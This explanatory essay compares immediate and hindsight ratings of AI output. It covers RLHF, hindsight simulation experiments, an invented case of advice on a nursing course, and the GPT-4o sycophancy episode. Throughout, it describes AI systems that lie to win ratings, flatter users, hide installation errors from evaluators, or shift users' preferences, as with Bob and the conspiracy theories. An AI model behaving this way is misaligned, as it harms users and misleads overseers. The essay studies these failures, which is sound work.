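# Rating AI behaviour after the fact: seeing the outcome versus being changed by the AI

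## What are the two ways of rating an AI after the fact?

Developers train AI systems partly on ratings. An evaluator, who may be a paid contractor, a user or another AI model, judges the system's output, and training makes highly rated kinds of behaviour more common. The evaluator usually gives the rating as soon as the interaction ends, before anyone knows its consequences. The developer can also ask for a rating later, after the user has acted on the output and experienced the results.

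A later rating may well differ from the earlier one, for two separate reasons. The evaluator may have learned what happened, for example that the recommended laptop broke or the diet worked. Or the interaction may have changed what the evaluator believes, wants or accepts, so that the same result now looks better or worse to them. Learning what happened can remove the reward for a pleasing falsehood. Changes in the evaluator are less welcome, because they can lead the evaluator to reward the AI for whatever caused them.

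### How ratings train a model

The usual method for turning ratings into behaviour is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) described the version that became standard for language models. The team, at OpenAI, hired 40 contractors to write example answers to a set of prompts, and trained the language model GPT-3 to imitate those answers. The contractors then ranked several outputs for the same prompt. The team used these rankings to train a reward model, a second network that predicts, as a single number, how well the contractors would like a piece of text. Finally, the language model produced new answers, the reward model scored them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusted the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely.

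That last step used about 31,000 prompts and no human labels. The reward model replaced the contractors, and it carried over whatever it had learned from their rankings, including their mistakes. Ouyang and colleagues said that the procedure fits a model to the stated preferences of a particular group, in their case mostly the contractors and the researchers who instructed them. They did not claim that it captures human values in general.

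A little mathematics shows what the reward model can and cannot pick up. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, write the probability that an evaluator prefers interaction s to interaction s′ in the form that most work on RLHF assumes:

P(s preferred to s′) = σ(β(R(s) − R(s′)))

Here R is the value the evaluator places on an interaction, σ is the S-shaped logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1, and β measures how consistently the evaluator picks the interaction they value more. The formula uses only the difference between the two values, so it doesn't distinguish between an interaction valued more because it helped the person and one valued more because it flattered them. A record of choices alone doesn't include the reason either.

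RLHF is now one part of a longer training process. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) places it alongside imitation of example answers and reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check. Ratings matter most where a program can't check the answer, as with advice to a person about their own life.

Lambert describes reinforcement learning as a very strong optimiser, but here it optimises a score that only stands in for what people want. Typically, the score keeps climbing while the real quality of the answers rises for a time and then falls. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Lambert's examples include long, confident-sounding answers that help no more than short ones, and sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Developers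 usually limit the damage by penalising the model for drifting too far from its starting version, but Lambert regards some over-optimisation as unavoidable while the score comes from a learned model of preferences.

This can happen without the system intending anything. The algorithm samples many answers and strengthens those that score well. If answers that mislead the evaluator or alter their tastes score well, such answers become more common. Below, words like "deceptive" therefore describe how a behaviour affects the person who encounters it, without implying a motive.

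### Why the time of rating matters

For many uses of AI, an answer's value depends on what happens after the person acts on it. A product recommendation, for example, is good if the product does what the buyer needs. An evaluator who rates the recommendation immediately has to guess whether it will, based largely on what the AI has just told them. Liang and colleagues' central point is that an immediate rating contains a forecast, which the AI's own output can distort. A system that raises expectations will then get high ratings whether or not those expectations are met.

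Ratings can change a lot once people see the outcome. Liang and colleagues had volunteers shop in a mock online store with the help of a chatbot that the team had trained on immediate ratings. The volunteers rated it 3.74 out of 5 on average when the conversation ended, and 2.65 after those who had bought something learned whether the item met their requirement.

ChatGPT had a related problem in April 2025. OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, on 25 April and withdrew it four days later, after the model had endorsed harmful and delusional statements, according to Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*. OpenAI trains its models partly on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that people give ChatGPT's replies. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI explained that it had given too much weight to short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions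 with ChatGPT develop over time. That is the company's own diagnosis, but it fits the mechanism, because a thumbs-up given seconds after a flattering reply cannot reflect anything the user later did because of that reply.

Asking people to rate an AI later lets them take the outcome into account, but their preferences may also have changed by then. Someone who has talked with an AI every evening for three months knows more about how its advice worked out, and may also have come to want different things during those conversations. Their rating would reflect both.

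### Two questions about any later rating

It helps to ask two questions about a rating and answer them separately. The first is whether the evaluator knows the outcome, meaning what happened after the person acted on the AI's output. The second is whether the interaction has changed the evaluator's criteria, meaning what they value and the standards they use to judge an outcome.

Write θ0 for the criteria a person held before the interaction and θ1 for the criteria they hold after it. A rating is then V(θ, seen) or V(θ, unseen), depending on whether the evaluator has seen the outcome. Either answer can go with either answer to the other question, which gives four combinations:

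- V(θ0, unseen) is the rating of someone who still judges as they did at the start and does not yet know how things turned out. A rating at the end of a short exchange is normally of this kind.
- V(θ0, seen) keeps the original criteria and adds the facts.
- V(θ1, unseen) comes from someone whom the interaction has changed but who has not yet met the consequences. A rating at the end of a long series of conversations can easily be of this kind, although nothing about the form the user fills in would reveal it.
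- V(θ1, seen) is what a developer gets by going back to the same person months later and asking how it all went.

Research has tended to vary either what the evaluator knows or what the person prefers, while holding the other fixed. Liang and colleagues treat the person's preferences as fixed and change only the evaluator's knowledge, using a model to simulate the outcome and showing it to the evaluator before the rating. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) instead considers preferences that can change and that the AI's actions can influence.

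Their θ is broader than the one used here. It covers a person's whole cognitive state, including beliefs and emotions, so finding out that a purchase went wrong could count as a change in θ. Under the narrower definition it does not, because learning the outcome adds a fact without changing the person's standards. The interaction may also give a person beliefs that learning the outcome does not correct. Someone who rates the AI while holding those beliefs is also a changed evaluator, even if their values are the same.

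### An invented example

The following case is invented, and so are its numbers. Ana left nursing some years ago and wants to go back. She asks an AI system about an expensive retraining course. The course carries no accreditation, so it will not get her a nursing post. The AI can see this in the course records and Ana cannot. (The set-up resembles the course-advising task that Liang and colleagues used in simulation, where the chatbot saw a table of each course's features and the student had to ask.) Consider three policies, a policy being a settled way of behaving that training could strengthen:

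- Policy H, the honest one, tells Ana that the course is not accredited. She is disappointed, keeps her money and finds a slower route back.
- Policy D, the deceptive one, tells her that it is accredited. She enrols, and discovers at the end that no hospital will accept the certificate.
- Policy C, the changing one, tells her the truth about the course. Over the following weeks it also persuades her that paid work no longer matters. She stops looking for a way back and is content.

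Ana rates the AI out of 10. She gives her first rating at the end of the first conversation, before policy C has had time to change her mind about anything.

| Whose criteria, and what Ana knows | H (honest) | D (deceptive) | C (changing) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original criteria, outcome unseen: V(θ0, unseen) | 6 | 9 | 7 |
| Original criteria, outcome seen: V(θ0, seen) | 7 | 2 | 2 |
| Criteria after the interaction, outcome unseen: V(θ1, unseen) | 6 | 9 | 10 |
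| Criteria after the interaction, outcome seen: V(θ1, seen) | 7 | 2 | 10 |

Ana gives D the highest rating immediately after the advice, because she has just heard that the course will get her back to work and has no reason to doubt it. In hindsight, H rates highest by her original criteria, because the lie has come out and because Ana, when she still wanted to nurse, would have counted a contented life without nursing as a failure of the advice. Ana herself later rates C highest.

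"Criteria after the interaction" means the criteria that each policy leaves Ana with. Policies H and D do not change what she wants, so for them θ1 is the same as θ0, and the last two rows of their columns repeat the first two. Only the column for C changes. This matters for training because later ratings judge each policy by the criteria it left the user with, rather than judging all three by the same criteria.

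The formula from RLHF gives a sense of how strong the incentives are. This example sets β to 1, an arbitrary choice, and uses the ratings as the values R. At the end of the first conversation, Ana rates D 3 points above H, so the evaluator in the formula would choose D over H about 95 per cent of the time. Her own later rating puts C 3 points above H, so the evaluator would choose C over H equally often. Waiting therefore replaces the reward for lying to Ana with an equally strong reward for changing her.

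You can't tell from a rise or fall between the two dates which of the two things has happened. Ana's rating goes from 6 to 7 under H and from 7 to 10 under C, so in both cases the advice seems better in hindsight. But the increase of 3 under C combines two larger, opposite changes. Seeing the outcome would lower the rating by 5, to 2, if she kept her original criteria, and the change of criteria then raises it by 8, to 10.

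Even that split depends on which change comes first. If persuasion changes Ana's criteria before she sees the outcome, her rating goes from 7 to 10 at once, and the outcome then makes no difference. She has no paid work, but she no longer cares about it. Showing her more facts would not bring back her old rating, because the persuasion has changed how she weighs them.

Nobody in the story actually gives C the 2 it receives by the original criteria. Under D, Ana still wants to nurse when she learns the truth about her certificate, so a developer can simply ask her. Under C, Ana has changed by the time the outcome arrives and no longer minds it, so someone has to work out how she would have judged it before she changed, for instance by describing the likely outcome to her at the start and recording what she thinks.

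The table alone doesn't show that policy C is bad, because a change in a person is not in itself a harm. People often revise what they want, with or without an AI, and they often seek help in doing so. Carroll and colleagues point to teaching assistants and therapy chatbots as systems whose influence on the user may be the main reason for having them. They also observe that changing the story in one of their toy examples, while keeping the mathematics the same, can make the influence seem desirable.

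The same applies to Ana's case. Suppose that nursing had twice made her ill, that she was going back mainly out of guilt towards former colleagues, and that she had enough to live on. Weeks of patient conversation led her to see that she did not need the job. The numbers in the table could all stay the same, but many people would now take the 10 more seriously than the 2. Since the ratings are identical in both versions, they don't settle whose criteria should count.

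## What does showing the evaluator the outcome achieve?

Ana's rating of policy D, the lie about accreditation, falls from 9 to 2 only because she learns a fact she was missing. In cases like this, showing evaluators the outcome before they rate should remove the reward for lying. Liang and colleagues argued this formally and tested it by training small language models on both kinds of rating. The final version of their paper appeared in the Findings of the Association for Computational Linguistics in July 2026.

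### The forecast inside an immediate rating

In their model, a person first talks with the AI and then acts without it, and utility counts only from the second phase.

Let s be the state of the world when the conversation ends, for example whether the course is really accredited, and let z be the person's state of mind at that moment, including whatever the AI has led them to believe. EU(s, z; θ) is the utility that a person with criteria θ can expect if the world is in state s and they act as someone in state of mind z would. The state of mind matters because a person who thinks a course is accredited may well enrol.

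The person doesn't know s. They have a belief about it, b(s | z), which depends on what they have just heard. If they rate the advice now, the best they can do is average over that belief. Liang and colleagues call the result the foresight value:

V_foresight = average of EU(s, z; θ), with s drawn from b(s | z)

The hindsight value has the same form but takes s from somewhere else. A simulator, which they call a world model, supplies it from its own information w, and w leaves out the conversation:

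V_hindsight = average of EU(s, z; θ), with s drawn from P(s | w)

The AI's words affect z, which appears twice in the foresight value because it determines both what the person will do and what they believe about the world they will act in. The AI can therefore raise this value by helping the person choose well or by making a bad choice look good. In the hindsight value, z affects only what the person does, so the AI can raise that value only by leading the person to act in a way that turns out better.

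In this invented example, a customer needs a television with 8K resolution and the shop has none. An honest chatbot tells her so, and she buys nothing, for a utility of 0. A dishonest chatbot says that a certain set has 8K, and she buys it, 90 per cent sure that the claim is true. If a suitable set is worth 1 to her and an unsuitable one −1, the lie has a foresight value of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8 and a hindsight value of −1. With β set to 1 in the preference formula, an evaluator would prefer the lie to the honest answer 69 per cent of the time before seeing the outcome and 27 per cent of the time afterwards.

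The simulator does not have to be accurate for this to work. It will make mistakes, but the AI's replies to the customer do not affect them, so the AI gains nothing by trying to distort the simulation. Liang and colleagues argue that this holds even when the AI's own model does the simulating, as long as its prompt leaves out the conversation. The simulator's mistakes can still affect training, however. For example, if it overrates one brand of laptop, training will favour chatbots that recommend that brand, even if everything they tell the customer is true.

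### Evaluators who see only part of the work

An evaluator can also be wrong about what the AI has already done. AI agents increasingly run commands, read web pages and edit files out of the user's sight, and the user rates what they can see. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analysed what RLHF rewards in that situation.

In this model, the evaluator sees only some observations of what happened, forms a belief about the rest, and prefers whichever piece of work has the higher expected value under that belief. Let G be the true value of a piece of work and G_obs the value the evaluator estimates from what they see. Standard RLHF assumes that evaluators see everything, so it learns G_obs rather than G and trains the AI to maximise how good the work looks.

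Lang and colleagues then define two errors. E⁺ is the average amount by which the evaluator overrates a policy's work, and E⁻ is the average amount by which they underrate it. It follows from the definitions that

average G_obs = average G + E⁺ − E⁻

The policy that looks best may not be the one that is truly best. If neither is best by the other's measure, the best-looking policy has a higher average G_obs and a lower average G than the truly best one. By the equation, its E⁺ − E⁻ must then be larger, so the evaluator overrates its work more, underrates it less, or both. Lang and colleagues call the first result deceptive inflation. They call the second overjustification, where the AI does worse work to make its good work visible. They prove that RLHF with unlimited data must produce at least one of the two whenever the policies differ in this way, assuming that the same state of the world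 always produces the same observation.

Their main example is an agent that installs software for a graphics card while the evaluator reads the log. The agent can add an instruction that discards error messages. If the log doesn't mention one of the packages, the evaluator can't tell whether the agent never tried to install it, or tried, failed and hid the error. An evaluator who thinks the agent is unlikely to hide errors will prefer this log to one that shows an error, so RLHF trains the agent to hide its errors. In a small simulation, the agent switched between hiding errors and installing openly at exactly the level of evaluator suspicion that the theory predicted.

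Making the evaluator more suspicious only partly solves the problem. In another example, a package prints no message when it installs correctly, and a very suspicious evaluator assumes that the agent skipped the installation. The agent therefore learns to print a long log that the evaluator would rather not read.

Developers could instead try to correct for what the evaluator can't see. Lang and colleagues did this by building the evaluator's beliefs into the training in four toy cases where standard RLHF had failed. The agent learned the best policy in three of them, though the team attributed one of those successes to luck. But the ratings may still lack the necessary information. A successful installation looks the same to the evaluator whether or not the agent suppressed error messages, so no amount of comparing logs will reveal how much the evaluator would mind the suppression.

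Liang and colleagues point out that this analysis stops at the end of the interaction, whereas theirs follows what the user does next. But seeing the outcome can also help with hidden work, though only when that work has noticeable consequences. For example, if a package never installed, the programs that need it will not run, and the user will find out.

The evaluator also has to learn the outcome from a source the AI does not control. Lang and colleagues mention an AI that manages someone's savings and falsely assures them that the savings are growing. They leave such cases out of their analysis, but a hindsight rating based on the AI's report of the outcome would have the same weakness as an immediate rating.

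### Can people allow for an unreliable AI without seeing outcomes?

Partial observation would do no harm if evaluators knew exactly how the AI behaves and reasoned perfectly, because, as Lang and colleagues note, their estimates would then be right on average. Evaluators would know that this agent hides its errors, so they would mark down a log with no error messages. The team calls this case unrealistic, but people who use the same assistant repeatedly might get partway there by learning how far to trust it.

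In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had participants answer 30 two-option questions, mostly on physics and probability, and then discuss five of them with a language model instructed to argue for a particular answer. In the first four discussions, a "helpful" assistant always argued for the correct answer and an "unhelpful" one always argued for the wrong answer. In the fifth, the assistant always disagreed with the participant, and the researchers recorded whether the participant gave in.

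In the first experiment, participants learned the correct answer after each discussion. In the fifth discussion, the helpful assistant persuaded 95 per cent of them and the unhelpful one 61 per cent. In the second experiment, which left out this feedback, the figures were 90 and 89 per cent, even though the unhelpful assistant had already given four wrong answers in a row.

Because those experiments took place at different times, Jones and colleagues ran a third with 420 participants, whom they assigned at random to receive feedback or not. They also made persuasion harder. The last question was now the one that the participant had answered correctly with the most confidence, and the assistant argued for the wrong answer. Some participants saw only a one-line hint. Among those who had full conversations, the results were:

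| | Helpful assistant persuaded | Unhelpful assistant persuaded |
|---|---|---|
| With feedback | 67% | 21% |
| Without feedback | 38% | 48% |

The gap in the top row is larger than chance would produce, but the gap in the bottom row is not. So people learned to discount bad advice only when someone told them the right answers. Trust tended to start high and fall when the assistant turned out to be wrong, so people who never discovered the errors kept trusting it.

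Participants had some ability to recognise false claims. Pooling the experiments, Jones and colleagues estimated that people who began 90 per cent confident in their answer were about 17 percentage points easier to persuade of a true answer than a false one. For people who began 50 per cent confident, the difference was about 1 point. An immediate rating should therefore be most reliable when the evaluator knows the subject well, but people often ask for advice on subjects they don't know.

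These experiments measured whether people followed advice. Nobody rated the assistant to train it, and most of the participants in the first three experiments were young psychology students. The results still bear on the foresight value, because a person who can't tell a reliable adviser from an unreliable one will forecast equally good results from both. The study also gave unusually prompt and unambiguous feedback. Jones and colleagues observe that feedback on financial or career advice may come late and reflect many other causes, and that some political and personal questions never get a clear answer.

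### How much of the future does the evaluator need to see?

Consequences can go on for years, and an evaluator can only look at so many of them. Liang and colleagues calculated how much the cut-off matters. In their model, the person receives some reward at each step after the conversation, between a minimum r_min and a maximum r_max. Later steps count for less, by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, so that a reward t steps away has weight γ^t. If the evaluator sees N steps, the unseen remainder can change the difference in value between two interactions by at most

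γ^(N+1) (r_max − r_min) / (1 − γ)

The usual formula, applied to the difference in value plus or minus this margin, then gives upper and lower bounds on the probability that the evaluator prefers one interaction to the other.

If γ = 0.9 and rewards lie between 0 and 1, the total can be at most 10. With N = 0, which is how Liang and colleagues classify ordinary RLHF, the margin is 9, so the bound is almost uninformative. The margin falls to about 1.09 at N = 20 and about 0.046 at N = 50. If two interactions are equally good, an evaluator who saw everything would choose each half the time. With β = 1, an evaluator who sees 20 steps might choose one of them anywhere from 25 to 75 per cent of the time. After 50 steps, the range is about 49 to 51 per cent.

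The necessary horizon depends heavily on γ. If distant consequences matter more and γ is 0.99, the margin at N = 50 is still about 60 out of a possible 100, and reducing it to 0.046 would take around 760 steps. A short horizon may be enough for a television, but advice about a career or a marriage could need a very long one.

The bound covers only the part of the future that the evaluator doesn't see. It assumes that the simulation accurately shows the steps the evaluator does see, that the evaluator chooses according to the formula, and that their criteria stay the same. It gives no guarantee if any of these assumptions fails.

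### Training on simulated outcomes

Letting real people act on bad advice to collect better ratings would be slow and sometimes harmful, so Liang and colleagues simulated the outcomes. They call this method reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS). In their three advice tasks, a chatbot helps a customer choose a product, a restaurant or an online course. Each scenario offers three options, each with a price and eight features. The chatbot can see the full table, which marks some features as unspecified, but the customer has to ask.

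The team trained two of Meta's open models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, as chatbots. A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customer, simulated the outcome and acted as the evaluator. For each task, it compared pairs of conversations with two different stores and picked the store whose service was more satisfactory. This produced 10,000 comparisons for training and 1,000 for validation. In the immediate version, the evaluator chose straight after the conversations. In the "partial hindsight" version, it first received limited information about the outcome, such as whether the purchase met the customer's requirement.

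They then measured satisfaction and true utility. Satisfaction is the simulated customer's rating, rescaled to run from −1 to 1. True utility is −1 if the customer bought something that lacked the required feature and 0 if they bought nothing. If the purchase had the feature, utility is the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price the customer paid, so the best possible purchase scores 1.

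These are the results for Llama-2-7B in the shopping task, using PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm for RLHF:

| Ratings used in training | Satisfaction | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| Partial hindsight, Llama-3.1-70B simulating | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| Partial hindsight, the chatbot's own model simulating | 0.49 | 0.12 |

Training on immediate ratings produced almost perfect satisfaction and very bad purchases. Only an unsuitable purchase has negative utility, so an average of −0.71 means that at least 71 per cent of the simulated customers bought something without the feature they needed. Satisfaction rose during training while utility fell, as one would expect from Goodhart's law.

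Hindsight made the average utility positive, though still modest. Even a perfect chatbot would average less than 1, because in some scenarios no option is suitable and the best score is 0. In the last row, which matters most for the theory, the simulator was the chatbot's own model. It was less accurate than the larger model, but most of the improvement remained, as expected if the improvement comes from keeping the simulation separate from the sales talk.

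The team also used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which adjusts the model on a fixed set of comparisons without a separate reward model. Immediate ratings again gave high satisfaction (0.95) and negative utility (−0.51). Partial hindsight raised utility to 0.18. Immediate ratings did significantly more harm with PPO, possibly because PPO keeps generating and scoring new answers, which gives it more chances to find ones the evaluator wrongly likes.

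In one test conversation, a customer wanted the cheapest television that could play 3D films. Sets at $1,807 and $1,475 could, and the table did not specify whether a third, at $953, could. The chatbot trained on immediate ratings said that all three could, and the customer bought the cheapest. The chatbot trained with hindsight said that the third set's 3D capability was not specified and recommended the one at $1,475.

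In another conversation, the hindsight-trained chatbot wrongly told a customer who wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks that only the $950 model had them. A $770 model had them too, but the customer bought the $950 one. Learning later that its racks do adjust would not reveal the error, because the customer got the feature they wanted. The evaluator could notice the error only if they also knew about the models the customer didn't choose.

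Some of the effect carried over to other tasks. Liang and colleagues took Llama-3-8B models trained only on shopping conversations and ran them on existing tests of truthfulness and privacy. On one set of tests for hallucination (producing false statements), average accuracy was 0.44 before training, 0.43 after training on immediate ratings and 0.50 after hindsight training. On a test of sycophancy, the share of answers that shifted with the user's stated preferences was 0.685 before training, 0.700 after training on immediate ratings and 0.667 after hindsight training. Hindsight training on shopping conversations therefore seems to have made the model somewhat more truthful on other tasks, but it had little effect on the model's tendency to agree with people.

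### Testing the trained chatbots on people

The experiments described so far used simulated customers. For the mock online store study mentioned earlier, Liang and colleagues recruited 200 people and gave each of them one of ten shopping scenarios. Half the participants used a Llama-3-8B chatbot trained with DPO on immediate ratings, and the other half used one trained with DPO on partial hindsight. Participants could ask about the feature they needed or about the price, received replies the chatbot had generated in advance, and decided whether to buy. Everyone rated the service twice, before and after buyers learned the outcome. Buyers then chose whether to keep or return the product, and the team used this choice to measure regret.

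| | Immediate ratings in training (RLHF) | Hindsight in training (RLHS) |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

The two chatbots' ratings in the top row are nearly the same, so a developer who collected only those ratings would have had no reason to prefer either chatbot, although one was leaving its customers much worse off. The other three differences were all far larger than chance would explain. People's first ratings of the chatbot trained on immediate ratings did not correlate significantly with how well they had actually done, but their first ratings of the other chatbot did. This suggests that immediate ratings become more informative when the AI is not misleading people.

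In simulation, satisfaction dropped from 0.97 to 0.41 under hindsight training, which suggested a trade-off between honesty and satisfaction. But real people gave the more honest chatbot almost the same first rating as the other one, at least in this shop. The study with real people used a different model and training algorithm, so the two results aren't directly comparable.

The team also checked whether the simulated evaluator, Llama-3.1-70B, judged as people do. In ten scenarios, 30 people each compared two stores, and the majority agreed with the model every time. Its decisions about what to buy matched theirs 95 per cent of the time. But ten majority votes are a small sample, and the task had a clear requirement and a clear answer, so the results give little idea of how well a model would predict people's reactions to advice about their health or families.

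### What these experiments leave untested

The human study supports the claim that learning the outcome corrects people's ratings when their criteria stay fixed, and that a chatbot can learn to be more truthful from simulated corrections of this kind. In the previous section's notation, the correction is the move from V(θ0, unseen) to V(θ0, seen).

The study couldn't have found a change in criteria, because the researchers assigned each participant a fixed requirement, such as 8K resolution, and scored the purchase against it in a session of about five minutes. A chatbot that persuaded someone that resolution doesn't matter would not have raised that person's true utility. The theory has the same restriction, since θ is the same in the foresight and hindsight values. Lang and colleagues also assume a single evaluator with a fixed reward function, and they say that their evaluator has no internal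 state, such as a mood, that could change.

Even for someone with fixed criteria, the experiments differ from the theory. In the formula, the simulator works without the conversation, and the AI can affect the hindsight value only through what the person does. In the experiments, the evaluator judges the outcome together with the conversation, which can influence how people take bad news. For example, a chatbot might say in advance that no television at this price is perfect, or be so pleasant that the customer blames the manufacturer. A later section discusses whether to hide the conversation from the evaluator.

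The simulated customers were told to give the lowest satisfaction rating for "misleading or incorrect information" and the highest for clear and accurate answers, which may also have made things easier. People outside an experiment apply their own standards, and some will forgive a lie that others would not.

The outcomes were simple. For example, a buyer finds out immediately whether a television has 8K resolution. Participants who bought nothing received no further information, so a chatbot that talked someone out of a good purchase would not have looked worse in hindsight. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple simulation may not capture long chains of cause and effect, and suggest that future versions should adapt to the situation and the individual user. The models they trained were small, with at most about 8 billion parameters. It is not yet known how the method performs with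 much larger models, which could simulate outcomes better but could also be more persuasive.

### GPT-4o and the thumbs-up

ChatGPT's sycophancy in April 2025 gives some idea of what immediate ratings can do in a widely used system. According to OpenAI's fullest explanation, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update that caused it combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and newer data. Each had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. One of them added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training as a new reward signal.

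OpenAI trains its models on a mixture of reward signals, including whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The company believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It says user feedback sometimes favours more agreeable answers and so probably made the sycophancy worse. The resulting model flattered people and also confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

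OpenAI's checks before release did not stop it. The automated tests looked good, but none of the tests OpenAI used to decide on releases measured sycophancy. The company also gave the model to a small group of users, who seemed to like it, and compared their ratings, preferences and usage with those for the existing version. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because of the positive signals from users, a decision it later called wrong.

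Immediate ratings were therefore used twice, in training the model and in deciding whether to release it. This is a poor way to catch the problem, since a model that has learned to win thumbs-ups will tend to win them in the trial too. The human study by Liang and colleagues showed the same weakness on a smaller scale, as people's first ratings barely differed between two chatbots of very different quality.

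The OpenAI case is weaker evidence than the experiments. OpenAI described its explanation as an early assessment, several things changed at once, and the company published no test isolating the effect of the thumbs-up signal. Also, not all of the bad behaviour involved a false forecast. If a chatbot urges someone to quit their job on impulse, they may regret it later, and a hindsight rating could reflect that regret. But flattery can be pleasant without promising anything, so there may be no outcome that would correct the rating.

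In its first statement on the episode, OpenAI said it was revising how it collects and uses feedback "to heavily weight long-term user satisfaction". That would take into account some of the consequences that a thumbs-up misses. But unlike hindsight simulation, it relies on people whose criteria may have changed by the time they give feedback.

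## How can a later rating reward the AI for changing the person who gives it?

An AI can score well by making its raters easier to please before they rate it. Carroll and colleagues built a formal model of when this happens.

### A model in which the person can change

Reinforcement learning usually describes a task as a series of steps. At each step the world is in some state, the AI takes an action, the world moves to a new state, and a fixed reward function gives the step a number. Training looks for the policy with the highest total. The dynamic-reward model (DR-MDP) of Carroll and colleagues lets the person's criteria change from step to step as well. It has five parts:

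- a set of states S that the world can be in;
- a set Θ of criteria that the person could come to hold;
- a set of actions A that the AI can take;
- a transition rule T(s_{t+1}, θ_{t+1} | s_t, θ_t, a_t), which gives the probability of the next state and the next criteria;
- a reward function R_θ(s, a, s′) for each θ in Θ, which scores a step as a person with those criteria would.

The AI's action appears in the transition rule, so it can affect the person as well as the world. Different criteria can give the same step different scores, so "the highest total reward" no longer defines a single best policy. The developer has to choose whose criteria to use when scoring each step, or let the method of collecting ratings determine this.

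One option is to score every step by the criteria the person holds at that step, which Carroll and colleagues call real-time reward. Another is to score the whole history by the criteria the person holds at the end, which they call final reward. Over H steps, numbered from 0 to H − 1, the totals are:

real-time reward = sum of R_{θ_t}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})

final reward = sum of R_{θ_H}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})

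Final reward is attractive because people tend to refine their wants and judgements over time, so a verdict at the end ought to be the best informed. But the AI's actions help determine θ_H, and therefore which version of the person gives the verdict.

Judging whether an AI influenced someone also requires knowing how that person would have developed without it. Carroll and colleagues compare each policy with one in which the AI always does nothing. By their definition, an objective creates an influence incentive if every best policy under it makes people's criteria develop differently than they would if the AI did nothing. This includes changes that are only side effects and add nothing to the score.

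### Bob and the conspiracy theories

Their main example has one person, Bob, and two possible sets of criteria. At each step, the AI can show Bob conspiracy theories, which makes him a conspiracy theorist, or do nothing. If it does nothing, Bob keeps his original criteria or returns to them. Nothing else in the world changes.

By his original criteria, Bob rates being shown conspiracy theories at −100 and being left alone at 10. By his altered criteria, the ratings are 100 and −100 respectively. The two ratings for being left alone come from an example in the paper's appendix, about a tired woman whose AI trainer can nudge her to exercise, which Carroll and colleagues describe as mathematically identical to Bob's. The original Bob wants the AI never to show him conspiracy theories, even if he has become a conspiracy theorist, while the altered Bob wants it always to show him them, even if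 he has stopped being one.

These are the totals for a policy that always does nothing and one that always shows him conspiracy theories:

| Steps | Real-time reward: do nothing | Real-time reward: influence | Final reward: do nothing | Final reward: influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −100 | 10 | 100 |
| 2 | 20 | 0 | 20 | 200 |
| 3 | 30 | 100 | 30 | 300 |

Under real-time reward, the original Bob scores the AI's first action, so the AI gets -100 for influencing him. The altered Bob then gives it 100 at every later step, and from the third step on, its total reward is higher than if it had left him alone. This is true if leaving the original Bob alone earns anywhere from 0 to 33 per step.

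Under final reward, the AI is rewarded for influence from the first step. The AI shows Bob a conspiracy theory, Bob changes, and the changed Bob scores the action that changed him. His original objection is not counted in the total. Carroll and colleagues conclude that this objective gives the AI "carte blanche" to influence people.

They also prove a more general result about real-time reward, for cases with two sets of criteria, no randomness and a change that cannot be undone. If the AI can earn a higher average reward per step after the change than it could without the change, every optimal policy over a long enough period changes the person. The reward the AI initially loses by making the change is fixed, while the gains accumulate and eventually exceed it.

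One objection is that the payoffs are unrealistic. If becoming a conspiracy theorist would spoil years of Bob's life, the original Bob should score it far below −100, and lower still the longer it would last. Carroll and colleagues reply that the altered Bob could then raise his own score to compensate, and the two could keep adjusting their scores in response to each other forever. The objection is even weaker against final reward, because a policy that always influences Bob still earns 100 per step however low the original Bob's score is.

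A more serious problem is that adding up the points assumes that 100 points from one Bob are worth ten times as much as 10 points from the other. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that philosophers and economists dispute whether such comparisons mean anything. A developer who averages users' ratings still makes the comparison, because five stars from a user the AI has changed count as much as five stars from anyone else.

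### Is ordinary RLHF like final reward?

The closest match to final reward is when a user talks with a chatbot at length and then gives the whole conversation a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The reward model then learns to predict how people judge conversations they have just had. If the user instead rates each reply as it arrives, and the developer trains the chatbot to maximise the total of those ratings over the conversation, the objective resembles real-time reward.

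Carroll and colleagues also liken ordinary RLHF to final reward, although a contractor may read only a single reply. They treat each token, a word or piece of a word, as one step. Each token may slightly shift the contractor's criteria, and the contractor scores the reply by the criteria they hold at the end. A confident tone or a flattering opening could therefore change those criteria before the contractor gives a score. Carroll and colleagues admit that this is "somewhat stretching the interpretation of preference changes".

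The comparison needs several idealising assumptions:

- The state must contain enough information to identify the evaluator's criteria. A transcript says almost nothing about the contractor reading it, so Carroll and colleagues substitute the assumption that every contractor returns to the same starting criteria before each reply, perhaps because of the guidelines they work from.
- People with the same criteria in the same situation must change in the same way.
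- Training must cover the range of situations and criteria that the AI will meet in use.

Under these assumptions, the score already includes the effect of any change in the contractor, so training favours the replies that raise the score on average, even if the AI never detects the change. If the assumptions fail, the reward model learns a blend of ratings from different people at different moments. Carroll and colleagues argue that this would probably still reward influence, though in ways that are harder to predict, but they did not measure it.

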